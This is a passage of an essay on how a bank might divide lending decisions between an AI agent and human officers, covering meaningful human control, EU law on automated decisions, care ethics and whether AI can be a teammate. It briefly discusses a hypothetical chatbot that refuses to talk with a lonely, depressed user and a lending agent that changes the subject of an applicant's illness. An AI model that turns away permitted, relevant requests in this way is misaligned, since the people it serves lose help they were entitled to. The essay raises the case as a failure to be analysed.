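The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that delegating does not reduce responsibility. If hospital managers let a machine divide up the budget, they are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher answers that the decision to delegate can be blameless even when every possible budget would wrong some patients, and that nobody should bear the blame for a tragic choice. He takes the danger of agency laundering more seriously, in which people use a machine to obscure their own part in a harm. When Facebook's advertising system was found to have facilitated antisemitic ads, for example, the company pointed to the complexity of its algorithms.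 As a safeguard, Danaher proposes that before people delegate, they should openly discuss whether the choice really is tragic and whether the benefits outweigh the loss of human agency.

Few lending decisions would pass that test. If a flood relief fund could lend to only 40 of 100 equally deserving shops, an officer might reasonably be glad to leave the choice to a machine. But uncertainty about whether the baker can repay a loan does not make the decision tragic, and a bank that called it tragic would be making an excuse.

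### What meaningful human control requires

A natural response to the worry that nobody controls the system is to specify what control requires. "Meaningful human control" became a popular demand in the debate on autonomous weapons before anyone had defined it precisely. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) defined it using two necessary conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

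Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory of ordinary human action by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a phobia may fail the first condition, because they can recognise a good reason and still be unable to act on it. Someone who has been brainwashed may respond to reasons but fail the second condition, because the process belongs to somebody else. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an AI system as part of the process through which people act, and apply the same two conditions to it.

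Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. A system can give the right answers without doing this. In one example, an image classifier seemed to tell wolves from huskies perfectly, but it was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The test for tracking is therefore how the system would respond if the relevant facts were different.

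The lending agent could fail this test even if it predicts most defaults correctly. Suppose it marks down applicants with gaps in income because, in its training records, a gap usually meant that trade had collapsed. The baker's gap came from an illness that is now over. The bank looks at income to judge whether the business can repay. If the agent would rank the baker equally low whether the cause was illness or collapsed trade, it is tracking the gap rather than the bank's reason for looking at income.

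The definition leaves open whose reasons count. They may be the operator's, a designer's or a legislator's. Control also does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it, according to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, and is plainly culpable. Similarly, a manager who deliberately set the agent to refuse everyone with a history of illness might be in full control of a disgraceful policy.

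Tracing requires at least one person among those who design, deploy or use the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may justifiably blame or question them for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overrate the weapon because they lack training. Although no one in this example is ill-intentioned, the condition fails because no one meets both requirements.

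A similar split could occur in the lending team. The vendor's engineers know that the model handles irregular incomes badly, but they assume that the bank's staff make the real decisions, and their warning never reaches the bank. The manager has seen only the overall error rate and thinks the officers make the decisions. The officer expects to answer for the baker's refusal, but believes that the agent has already allowed for factors such as illness, so she signs it, as she has signed every other recommendation that week. Although a person signs every decision, tracking fails because the agent responds to gaps and not to what they mean for repayment. Tracing fails because nobody both understands this weakness and expects to answer for it.

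More time per file might not help her much. She needs to know where the agent is weak and to be able to act on what she finds. How often reviewers catch such errors is a separate, empirical question. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also argue that designers must not make it unduly difficult for users to check whether a system lets them do what they ought to do.

Under the same definition, a signature is not always necessary. Suppose the manager tests the agent on irregular incomes, restricts it to standard files, keeps checking a sample of its refusals and accepts that she will have to explain its mistakes. The 900 standard files could then be under meaningful human control even though no officer reads them. The bank could also change the agent's setting. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists. Similarly, the bank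 might add a box to the form where applicants can explain a gap in income, and send every completed box to an officer.

The control view can therefore be compatible with the performance view. The manager could adopt the most accurate split of the files and meet both conditions, as long as she understands and monitors it. The two views still conflict when nobody understands the most accurate system well enough to answer for it. The performance view would still favour using it, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would say it is out of control.

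One weakness of tracing for the baker is that it requires only one suitable person somewhere in the chain, who could be an engineer at the vendor whom no applicant will ever meet. A system could satisfy this requirement and still give the baker only a form letter.

### Owing someone a decision, or reasons

In his article, Sparrow also argues that respect for enemies in war requires, at a minimum, that someone accept responsibility for the decision to kill them, and that doing less treats them like vermin. This argument does not depend on finding someone to blame. He adds that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for a death and that person's reasons.

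The same argument applies to a loan, though much less is at stake. The baker has put years of work into a business and asks the bank to trust it. Having a machine decide on the request without any person considering it can seem insulting, even if the answer is correct. The strong version of this claim is that the bank owes the baker a decision made by a person. A weaker version is that it owes the baker reasons from a person who answers for the outcome, whether a person or a machine reached it first.

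Königs rejects Sparrow's argument from respect. He says that saving a life matters far more than sending a message of respect, and that the most powerful way to respect civilians is to avoid killing them, which might require autonomous weapons. He adds that respect can be expressed in other ways, such as monuments or a minute's silence. Sparrow himself, he points out, regards the link between unattributed killing and disrespect as a convention, and conventions can change. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to a later article by Sparrow, denies that autonomous weapons differ in this way from weapons that armies already accept.

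This is a serious problem for the claim to a human decision. In the earlier example, a bank that had officers decide every file out of respect for applicants would get 27 more decisions per thousand wrong than under the best split. An applicant who knew this might well prefer the agent, and it would be odd to insist on a human decision for the sake of someone who doesn't want one. A defender who replies that a human hearing is worth a small loss of accuracy is already weighing the hearing against other things instead of treating it as an absolute right.

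The claim that people are owed reasons is much stronger. Königs's substitutes, such as a monument, can't replace an explanation because they don't tell relatives why someone died. Giving reasons also need not make decisions worse. The agent can decide first, and an officer with the power to reopen the file can then explain the refusal and listen to the reply. If the baker learns that the gap in income was the problem, he or she can mention the illness. This works only if the officer understands the case well enough to say why the refusal is justified, or to admit that it isn't.

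### How European law expresses the view

European Union law contains elements of both arguments. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The law protects natural persons, so it covers a baker who trades as an individual but not a bakery that applies as a company.

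The right has exceptions. A bank may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it. If the bank relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision, which is closer to a hearing afterwards than to having a human decide from the start.

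A bank could try to avoid the word "solely" in Article 22 by adding a human signature at the end. The Court of Justice of the European Union made that harder in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will meet their payments. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving information from the agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the law would leave a gap in protection, because the lender usually can't explain how the agency reached the score.

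In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the Court considered who had real authority, not just formal authority. The case concerned a score from a separate company, but the reasoning depends on how much a recommendation determines the outcome, so it also poses a problem for any lender whose officers sign nearly everything an agent recommends.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the Court considered what explanation people are owed for an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The ruling mainly interprets Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. The Court held that the customer must receive an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula is not enough, but telling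 people how different data would have changed the result may help. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. A useful explanation for the baker might be that the application would have succeeded without the four-month gap in income.

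Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. These requirements overlap substantially with the tracing condition and require much more than a signature. The Act classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud, and requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

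Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties would apply to credit assessment from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest.

### Who defends human control in 2026

Some companies that build AI systems now defend human oversight, partly because they do not fully trust what they have built. Anthropic uses a written constitution to train its Claude models. *Claude's new constitution* (2026), which the company published in January, states that when aims conflict during this phase of AI development, a model should generally put not undermining appropriate human oversight before even ethics, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. This reason is provisional, since it would lose force if people could verify that a model's values and judgement were sound.

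In October, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation, within boundaries set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight. It also lists human agency among the values that models should follow. Both companies care most about whether people can direct and correct a model. A model could meet that standard while deciding every loan application at a bank, if the bank had told it to.

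Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists on 30 October that granting AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, and that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight (Catholic World News, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, 2026). His argument does not depend on how good the models are. His worry about personhood resembles Sparrow's point about punishment, because the people behind a machine could more easily avoid responsibility if the machine officially held it.

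Governments have been slower to agree, even about weapons, where the demand for meaningful human control began. After 13 years of discussion, they decided at a UN arms conference in Geneva on 21 November to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), but governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

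## The case for starting from what people owe one another

Suppose the bank has done what both of the other views require. Its agent makes fewer mistakes than the officers, and the manager has tested it, checks a sample of its refusals and will answer for its errors. The agent correctly refuses the baker's application and sends an automated message. The officer who arranged the loan for the baker's first shop hears about it from the baker a month later. The refusal was correct and the manager was in control, yet many people would feel that the bank had treated a long-standing customer badly.

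People who hold the relational view take that feeling seriously. They begin by asking who is involved and what those people owe one another. The officer owes the baker a fair hearing and an honest answer, owes the manager careful work, and owes the other officers a reasonable share of the difficult calls.

Such duties help answer the four questions about the baker's application. Whoever owes the baker an explanation should give it or make sure the baker gets one. The right to decide should go to someone who can also carry out the duties that come with the decision. A colleague may step in when someone neglects one of these duties, even if the work is otherwise accurate. The arrangement is good if everyone it affects, including applicants, gets what the others owe them.

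### Care ethics

*Images of Relationship* (Gilligan, 2005), a chapter first published in 1982, describes two eleven-year-olds who were asked whether a man named Heinz should steal a drug to save his wife's life. Heinz can't afford the drug, and the druggist won't lower the price. Jake said Heinz should steal it. He called the dilemma "sort of like a math problem with humans" and reasoned that a life is worth more than money. Amy thought Heinz should neither steal the drug nor let his wife die. If he went to jail, she pointed out, his wife might get sicker again and he couldn't get her more of the drug. She wanted Heinz and the druggist to talk until they found another way, such as letting Heinz pay later.

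Amy scored a full stage below Jake on psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's scale of moral development. Gilligan argues that the scale failed to capture Amy's reasoning. The interviewer wanted to know whether Heinz should steal the drug, while Amy took it for granted that he had to do something and was working out what. Two children can't show how boys and girls reason in general, and Gilligan uses them to illustrate a problem of interpretation, not a difference between the sexes. Lenders can run into the same problem. An agent that sorts applications into approvals and refusals is deciding whether to lend, as Jake decided whether Heinz should steal. An officer who asked what could be done for the applicant, as Amy did for Heinz, might think of a loan whose repayments start after the slow winter months.

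The philosopher Nel Noddings turned this way of thinking into an account of what happens between a carer and the person cared for. The carer puts her own projects aside, finds out what the other person is going through, feels moved to help, and responds. The other person then shows that they have received the care, even if only with a nod. Noddings holds in *Care Ethics, Caregiving, and Global Caring* that without this acknowledgement there is no caring relation, however hard the carer tried.

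Much of a loan officer's work is saying no, and this can be done with care. Noddings (2012), in *The caring relation in teaching*, expects carers to turn down some requests, because they lack the resources or disapprove of what the person wants, but they must then respond in a way that maintains the relation. For the officer, this could mean telling the baker plainly why the loan was refused and leaving the baker willing to come back next year. Noddings also separates the needs that people express from those that others assume they have. An application form mostly records assumed needs. It has a box for the sum, but perhaps nowhere to say that the baker would happily borrow less if the landlord allowed a later start. Noddings also thinks that caring requires competence, so a warm officer who misreads the accounts hasn't cared well for the baker.

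Tronto (2010), in *Creating Caring Institutions*, disagrees with Noddings's use of the family as a model for caring institutions. Families can leave a lot unsaid because their members already know roughly what the family is for, who has power in it and what each person likes. An institution has to work these things out openly. Tronto and Berenice Fisher divide care into four phases: noticing a need, taking responsibility for it, doing the work, and judging how well it met the need. In the lending team, the agent might notice the gap in the baker's income, the manager might be responsible for what happens to such files, and the officer might make the call. The baker is well placed to judge the result. One of Tronto's warning signs of bad care is an institution that excludes the people it serves from this judgement because they lack expertise. A bank that evaluates its agent only by counting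 defaults also leaves its borrowers out.

### Autonomy, community and the standing to complain

The philosophers Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar brought the related idea of relational autonomy to wide attention in an edited collection in 2000. On this account, people become able to make their own choices through their relationships with others, and bad relationships can damage that ability. After the refusal, the baker has to choose between waiting, borrowing elsewhere and giving up on the second shop. If nobody explains the refusal, the baker is still free to choose but has little information to base the choice on. An officer could do more harm by using the baker's trust to promote whichever product earns the bank the most.

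Writers who draw on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become persons through other people, look beyond the pair to the community. Sabelo Mhlambi argued in 2020 that AI developers had inherited a Western picture of the person as essentially rational, along with a history of excluding people who did not seem to fit it. Abeba Birhane, in a 2021 article on algorithmic injustice, also called for a move from the rational to the relational. Birhane would start with the people a system harms most, and considers technical corrections for bias inadequate by themselves.

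Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, apply Ubuntu to trust. They see trust as a relationship that people build over time, and reject the idea that a system becomes trustworthy by meeting legal and technical standards. In their account, anyone who uses an AI system has indirect relationships with those who designed it, deployed it and made laws about it. They want developers to work with communities over the long term and to record whom they consulted. They also prefer "respect for persons" to the more familiar "respect for autonomy", because it takes account of people's ties as well as their choices. For the bank, this suggests talking to local shopkeepers before deciding how the agent should treat irregular incomes, which is sensible advice but doesn't help the bank decide who should phone the baker.

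Stephen Darwall's account of accountability is more useful there. If someone is standing on your foot, you could point out that you are in pain, which gives anyone who can help a reason to do so. You could also demand that the person get off because they have no business standing there. The demand gives them a different kind of reason, which depends on your authority to make it and their obligation to answer to you. Darwall calls such reasons second-personal, and treats being accountable as being answerable to someone with the standing to make a claim. The baker makes this kind of claim by ringing to ask why the bank refused the loan. If the bank only logs the call as feedback for improving the agent, it hasn't answered the baker, even if the agent improves.

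These accounts base the duties on different things. For Noddings, needs come before rights, and people learn of needs by listening. Darwall starts with claims, which people can have even against someone who has never listened to them. If the bank refuses a stranger with the same figures as the baker, Darwall's account gives the stranger an equal claim to reasons. Noddings would give some weight to the officer's long acquaintance with the baker. Amugongo and colleagues would also consider what the shops mean to the neighbourhood, while Tronto would ask how the bank settles such questions and who takes part. A manager can't simply adopt "the relational view", since these writers might give different advice about the same two files.

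### Acts that depend on who does them

On all of these accounts, the value of an act can still depend partly on who performs it. An apology is the clearest case. Suppose the manager discovers that the rule about gaps in income was a mistake. The agent could write a well-written letter to everyone the bank had wrongly refused, but if nobody at the bank reads or endorses it, nobody has apologised. If the manager reads the draft, means it and signs it, the baker has received an apology, and it hardly matters who chose the words.

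Breaking bad news is different, because the baker gets the news whether it comes from a person or an automated message. A person matters because the baker may then be upset, ask a question or mention the illness, and an officer who knows the file and has time to listen can respond. An officer who reads out a script and hangs up does little more than an automated message would.

Hearing an appeal requires a person with the power to change the outcome. The baker wants to put the case to someone who might be persuaded, so a sympathetic officer who can't reopen the file is not enough. The bank workers Lee and colleagues interviewed were in much the same position.

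A defender of the performance view would count all this as one more loss. That could work for bad news, where two ways of delivering the same message compete. It is less convincing for apologies, because a letter that nobody stands behind is something other than an apology, rather than a worse one. Whether an AI system could ever owe or offer an apology itself is a separate question.

If the bank accepted this, it could divide the work of refusing a loan between the agent and its staff. The agent checks the figures, drafts the reasons and lists any smaller or later loan that would qualify. An officer who can reopen the case reads the draft, phones the baker and asks whether the file leaves anything out. If a faulty rule caused the refusal, the manager apologises. The agent still collects documents and adds up deposits, because no one owes it to the baker to do those things by hand.

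If the bank refuses 300 of the 1,000 applications and each call to a refused applicant takes 20 minutes, officers spend 100 hours on the phone that they could have spent reading unusual files. Some applicants would also prefer a quick message to a conversation with a banker about their failings. Noddings advises treating people, as nearly as possible, as *they* would want, which here means asking them. The refusal message could name an officer and offer a call, which would take far fewer than 100 hours in total. But some applicants who would benefit from a call may be too embarrassed to request one.

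### One reply in two relationships

In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) use a psychological model of what people expect from different relationships, based on four functions. *Care* means meeting someone's needs without expecting anything in return, and *transaction* means exchanging benefits that each side keeps track of. *Hierarchy* coordinates people with unequal authority, and *mating* covers sexual and romantic bonds. The norms for each kind of relationship prescribe some of these functions and forbid others, more or less strongly. For example, people expect a parent to feed a hungry child for nothing, but they don't expect a restaurant owner to feed a customer who won't pay.

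Some evidence supports the model. In earlier research on a US sample, measures of these norms predicted people's moral judgements about behaviour in various relationships better than genetic relatedness, social closeness or interdependence did. That research concerned relationships between people, so it is still partly a guess whether the same expectations carry over to AI systems.

Earp and colleagues imagine a person who tells a chatbot that they are lonely and depressed and have nobody to talk to. The chatbot replies that it can't discuss the person's private life and suggests looking for help elsewhere. This reply would be a serious failure from a mental-health screener in a wellness app, but it might be a sensible limit for a maths tutor or a financial adviser. The lending agent could give the same reply to a baker who mentions depression while uploading a tax return.

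| Function | Mental-health screener and user | Lending agent and applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Users turn to a screener because they are in distress, so the reply fails them | Applicants expect courtesy but not counselling, so a kinder version might do |
| Transaction | A subscription fee does not excuse turning the user away | Both sides are there to arrange a loan, which is a reason to keep to the subject |
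| Hierarchy | The user may expect guidance, such as where to find urgent help | The bank may ask for financial records but has no authority over the baker's private life |

The comparison supports the lending agent's reticence, as does the possibility that applicants may not want a lender to store remarks about their health. But the illness also explains the gap in the baker's income. An agent that politely changed the subject would follow the norms of a financial relationship but miss a fact that could help the application succeed. It would do better to say that health can be relevant to an application and offer a conversation with an officer. Knowing the type of relationship narrows down what an agent should do, but somebody still has to look at the particular case.

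A conversation with an AI system usually involves a third party, the company that provides the system. Earp and colleagues call these relationships layered because the company shapes what the system will do and has interests of its own. They compare the company to parents who hire a nanny for their child under a contract they can end. Loving parents who ended it would try to prepare the child for the change, whereas a provider has no such concern for its users unless showing it is profitable. For instance, the companion app Replika stopped returning users' sexual advances after an update, and some users said the change had harmed them. The provider plays a smaller part when people run an open model on their own computers.

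The baker deals with two such companies, the bank and its vendor. If the agent is friendly, the baker may confide in it like an acquaintance, although what the baker says goes into a lender's records. An update could also make the agent colder or more persuasive overnight without anyone at the bank choosing that change. The officer may then have to explain the agent's new manner to a customer she has known for years.

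Earp and colleagues warn against drawing moral advice directly from their model, because it describes the expectations people in a society have and doesn't show that those expectations are good. Patients once expected to do as the doctor said, and in recent decades many have come to expect a share in the decision. An earlier survey would have accurately recorded patients' deference, but it wouldn't have shown that the deference was right. Even if loan applicants today expect to hear from a machine, the bank may still owe them more.

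### Evidence from end-of-life planning and peer support

Health care provides some early evidence on how AI changes relationships of this kind. In a short workshop paper, *Redistributing Voice and Responsibility*, Sim and Choo (2026) argue that when decisions depend on personal values, AI mainly changes who speaks, who decides and who bears responsibility. They base this on two of their earlier studies with colleagues.

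*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) examined advance care planning, in which people state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. The study asked 15 people, all aged 40 or over, to train an AI agent to speak for them. In four workshops, participants told the agent about their values and then considered five situations in which their heart might stop, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. They recorded whether they would want resuscitation, then saw the agent's recommendation.

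Participants said they agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases (87%), but it had matched their own first choice in only 56. In nine others, it recommended the opposite and they came round to its view, so they gave way in almost half the cases where they and the agent differed. Perhaps the agent's reasoning helped them see what they really wanted, as Sim and colleagues suggest when they compare it to a mirror. Or perhaps a fluent explanation talked them out of a considered choice. It is unclear which happened, because the study had no comparison group and the decisions were hypothetical.

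There is a need for an agent like this. Six of the 15 participants could not name anyone they trusted to decide for them, and earlier research found that human proxies misrepresent patients' wishes in about a third of cases. Even someone who strongly values human relationships should hesitate to insist on a human proxy for a person who has none. Participants imagined several roles for the agent, from helping people clarify their values to acting as a proxy whose decisions a human approves.

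The other study looked at peer support, in which people who have experienced mental-health difficulties help others who have them. In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?*, Sim, Lee and Choo (2025) had 12 trained supporters chat with a distressed client simulated by AI, while another part of the system suggested replies and displayed the client's emotions. Six mental-health professionals then reviewed recordings of the chats. The supporters engaged seriously with the client, but the professionals repeatedly found that the supporters had missed signs of distress or given advice too soon. This supports Noddings on competence and casts doubt on the assumption that a human presence is enough. Because the client was simulated, however, the study couldn't show how the conversations would have felt to a person in distress.

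From these studies, Sim and Choo identify three ways AI rearranges care. One is by changing *authority*, or who seems to hold the decision. An agent can gain authority without anyone granting it, for instance by seeming to refine what people have said. Participants in the planning study were wary when this happened, and wondered whether the agent would make "their" decision or the "right" one.

*Temporality* concerns when the AI system contributes and on whose behalf. A care plan is used on someone's behalf in the future, when they may be unable to correct it, so participants wanted it to be stable and limited in scope. In a live chat, rigid suggestions got in the way. *Visibility* concerns how prominent the system is. Supporters welcomed optional prompts in the background, but more directive suggestions could make supporters seem less present and shift responsibility away from them.

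The same features matter when the officer phones the baker. If she reads out the agent's ranking as if it were final, she gives the agent authority that the rulebook didn't. If the baker's circumstances have changed since the agent scored the file, the officer needs to be free to override the score. If prompts keep appearing on her screen while the baker is talking, she may stop listening. These are reasonable inferences about lending, but the evidence behind them comes from 33 people in small studies of health care. Sim and Choo add no new data, and their broader claim that participants cared more about relationships than technical accuracy needs testing in a larger study.

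### Unjust roles

Deriving duties from existing relationships risks preserving what is wrong with them. Caring work has long fallen to women, usually for low pay, and Tronto counts the division of this work by class, caste, gender and race as one sign that an institution cares badly. If the bank decides that a person should make every difficult call, it may give most of them to the officers customers and managers expect to be good at soothing people. Those officers would deal with angry customers while others did the analytical work that leads to promotion.

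In 2010, the philosopher Jennifer Parks considered whether machines might relieve women of some of this burden. She argued that robots could take over heavy and repetitive tasks, but that in some settings they could also cut off the people receiving care from human company. This suggests giving parts of the work to robots and sharing the rest more fairly among people.

Relational writers can also reply that they never meant to endorse every existing role. Relational autonomy gives them a reason to condemn relationships that leave people less able to choose for themselves. The philosopher Virginia Held proposed values for judging whether a caring relation is good, including attentiveness, mutual concern and trustworthiness. Randall (2018), in *Values in Good Caring Relations*, argues that Held overlooked competence and respect.

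The more independent standards the relational view borrows to make this reply, the less it is about relationships. Edwards (2009), writing about nursing, concludes that care ethics is least plausible where it is most distinctive. He argues that its more plausible forms are neither sufficiently distinct from nor superior to the "four principles" approach familiar in medical ethics. This is a serious criticism of care ethics as a complete moral theory, but it matters less to a bank, which needs to know whether the relational view would divide the work differently from the other two views. The case of the apology suggests that it sometimes would, whatever theory best explains why.

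### Favouring people one knows

An officer who has known the baker for years might stretch a rule for the second shop but apply it strictly to a newcomer with identical accounts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* lists such parochialism among the standard criticisms of the theory, and Tronto counts it as one of two dangers of care, along with paternalism. Noddings partly accepts favouring those we are close to. She defends a dog owner who pays for the dog's operation, although the money might have saved a child's life far away, because the owner took on a personal responsibility for the dog. Most people can sympathise with the owner, but a lender who acted on the same instinct could shut out whole neighbourhoods where nobody knows anyone at the bank.

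The best reply is that a relationship can give a particular officer a reason to listen to the baker and explain the result, while the bank applies the same repayment test to everyone. The agent could help enforce this by checking whether officers make more exceptions for customers they know.

That doesn't fully remove the advantage. An officer who knows the baker also knows about the illness, so the baker's file includes it, while the newcomer's file may lack a similar fact. The bank would have to compensate by giving strangers enough time to tell their stories, and perhaps by hearing them first. Darwall's account supports this better than Noddings's, since a person's claim to be heard is no weaker when nobody at the branch recognises them. But Noddings also distinguishes caring *for* people one meets from caring *about* people one will never meet, and thinks that governments are often better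 placed than individuals to meet needs at a distance. A bank could similarly take on duties to strangers that no single officer would feel.

### When relationships conflict

Suppose the officer has half an hour left in the day. The baker wants to appeal, another applicant will lose a lease tomorrow unless the officer answers, and a colleague has asked for help with a file she doesn't understand. The officer owes something to all three. The performance view at least offers a way to calculate what to do, whereas the relational view seems only to add obligations that the officer can't all meet.

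Noddings discusses the problem using the example of a teacher whose pupil hates mathematics and needs something else from her. Noddings says the teacher should put the school's demands aside for a while and build trust with the pupil. But she admits that other pupils are waiting to learn what the school prescribes, and she leaves the teacher to judge how to balance the two. Amy's answer to the Heinz dilemma has a similar weakness, because talking it out works only if the druggist will listen and the wife lives long enough.

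The performance view only partly avoids the problem. Its formula can't rank the three demands until someone decides how bad a lost lease is compared with an unheard appeal. Once someone has put figures on these harms, though, the bank can apply them to a thousand files in the same way, while officers who rely on their own judgement will settle similar conflicts differently. The relational view is therefore much better at identifying who owes a call than at deciding which calls to make first.

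Tronto would have institutions argue over these conflicts rather than hope for a theory that resolves them. She thinks any caring institution in a democratic society needs a place to debate whose needs count and how to meet them. Home-care workers, for example, should meet during paid hours to compare notes on difficult cases, and should have some say in the controls that managers place on them. In the lending team, officers could meet each week to review the appeals they postponed and the exceptions they made, and sometimes invite applicants to say how the decisions looked to them. The officer with half an hour left would still have to choose, but she would know how her colleagues had handled similar days, and the person she turned away would have somewhere to object.

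## Whether an AI system can be a teammate

The officer with half an hour left owed something to the colleague who wanted help with a file. The agent also asks for her help every time it defers a case to her, but it is less obvious that she owes it anything. Whether the agent counts as a teammate also affects how the bank should divide the work. A teammate may hold a role, take initiative and object to what others are doing, while a tool does nothing until somebody uses it. If the agent is a teammate, it might warn the officer that she is about to approve a loan based on two conflicting documents. If it is a tool, she will learn about the conflict only if she thinks to run a check.

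People who disagree about whether an AI system can be a teammate often mean different things by "teammate". Some mean that AI can do a teammate's work. Others mean that people treat it as a teammate, for example by thanking it or resenting its criticism. The most demanding claim is that an AI system can owe, and be owed, what teammates owe one another, such as honesty and a fair share of the effort. Each of these claims could be true without the others. People can grow fond of a system that performs badly. *Anthropomorphic cueing, social evaluation, and threat in stated willingness to collaborate with AI* (2026) points out that they can also resist one that performs well if it seems opaque or hard to hold accountable.

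### Interdependence, shared goals and initiative

The usual definition of a human–AI team favours the teammate view. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, say the term broadly refers to people and AI systems that work interdependently towards a shared goal. Members are interdependent when each one's results depend on what the others do. Suppose the officer learns on the phone that the baker was ill, the agent reworks its forecast, and the officer takes a new offer back to the baker. The officer and the agent each needed something from the other. Sarkar, a critic of the teammate idea, remarked in 2023 that nobody speaks of collaboration between a carpenter and a hammer, but the agent, unlike a hammer, revises its advice when the officer learns something new.

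It is harder to show that the agent shares the officer's goal. Richter and Schwabe (2025), in *There is No 'AI' in 'TEAM'! Or is there?*, accept that AI lacks consciousness, intentions and any inherent understanding of goals. They would still count it as a team member because its contributions complement those of people. Their example is a digital participant that adds ideas to a brainstorming session. In a study they cite, people who had this kind of help contributed less themselves, much as people do when they can leave the work to a colleague. But this doesn't show whether they regard the system as a colleague, since people also do less arithmetic once they own a calculator.

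A better practical argument for treating an AI system as a teammate is that it could take initiative. An officer can't ask a tool about a problem she hasn't noticed, but an agent that is free to speak up could suggest seasonal repayments for the baker, or point out that officers have been refusing unusually many applicants with gaps in their income.

Defenders add that a teammate need not resemble a person. A sheepdog, for example, can work with a shepherd without being one. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), a review of the dispute, reports the defenders' complaint that critics confuse teammates *of* humans with *human* teammates.

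*AI and Ethics When Human Beings Collaborate With AI Agents* (2022) makes another argument, this one about ethics. It argues that actions can each be correct and still lead to a wrong together, so people should assess the collaboration as a whole. For example, the agent might correctly record the gap in the baker's income as unexplained and leave the officer to ask about it. If the officer correctly follows a rule to look into only items the agent marks as urgent, nobody asks the baker. This is a good reason to examine how the parts of a mixed team fit together, but it doesn't require the agent to be a teammate, since a nurse and a badly designed drug chart can go wrong in the same way.

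### Supertools and false peers

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has opposed the teammate idea for decades. In 1997 he held public debates with Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab, who wanted software agents that know a user's interests and take initiative based on them. Shneiderman wanted software that users could understand and control. In a 2021 essay, *Human-Centered AI*, he predicts that future technologies are more likely to be "supertools" than partners.

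Shneiderman's main reason is responsibility. In his 2022 book, also called *Human-Centered AI*, he argues that computers are neither legally nor morally accountable, and that the words people use can make it more or less clear who is. He notes that the US Air Force stopped calling its drones unmanned and began calling them remotely piloted, to clarify that somebody is responsible for what they do.

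Shneiderman also thinks the metaphor leads to poor designs, because engineers who picture a teammate tend to copy what people do. One team had a rescue robot describe what its camera saw in text messages, when a photo would have given the operators more detail faster. Similarly, a chart of the baker's deposits might serve the officer better than an agent that chats about them. His argument that people are the creative force has weakened as AI systems have improved, but his point about responsibility would hold even if the agent had better ideas than the officers.

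Shneiderman's position is less restrictive than it may sound. He doesn't mind if users call their computers teammates, and he admires the Mars rovers, which detect obstacles by themselves while dozens of people at NASA control their systems. He could presumably accept an agent that warns the officer about conflicting documents. Acting without being asked doesn't make a system a teammate, just as it doesn't make a smoke alarm one.

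In *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?*, Evans, Robbins and Bryson (2023) focus on whose purposes an AI system serves. They argue that collaboration assumes parties of similar status, with comparable capacities for intentional action or moral responsibility. An AI system may have considerable freedom in how it pursues its goals, but at least one human always chooses those goals, and that person's interests may differ from those of the people who work with the system. They describe workplace AI as primarily an extension of capital, not labour, because most people's AI "co-workers" will probably belong to their employer.

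A loan officer who thinks of a friendly agent as a "teammate" may forget that the bank chose its goals and complain to it about the manager's targets, just as the baker may confide in a friendly lender. Employers choose human employees' goals too, but a human colleague told to push unaffordable loans could refuse, resign or quietly warn the baker. The agent would refuse only if somebody had trained it to, and the bank could then look for one that wouldn't.

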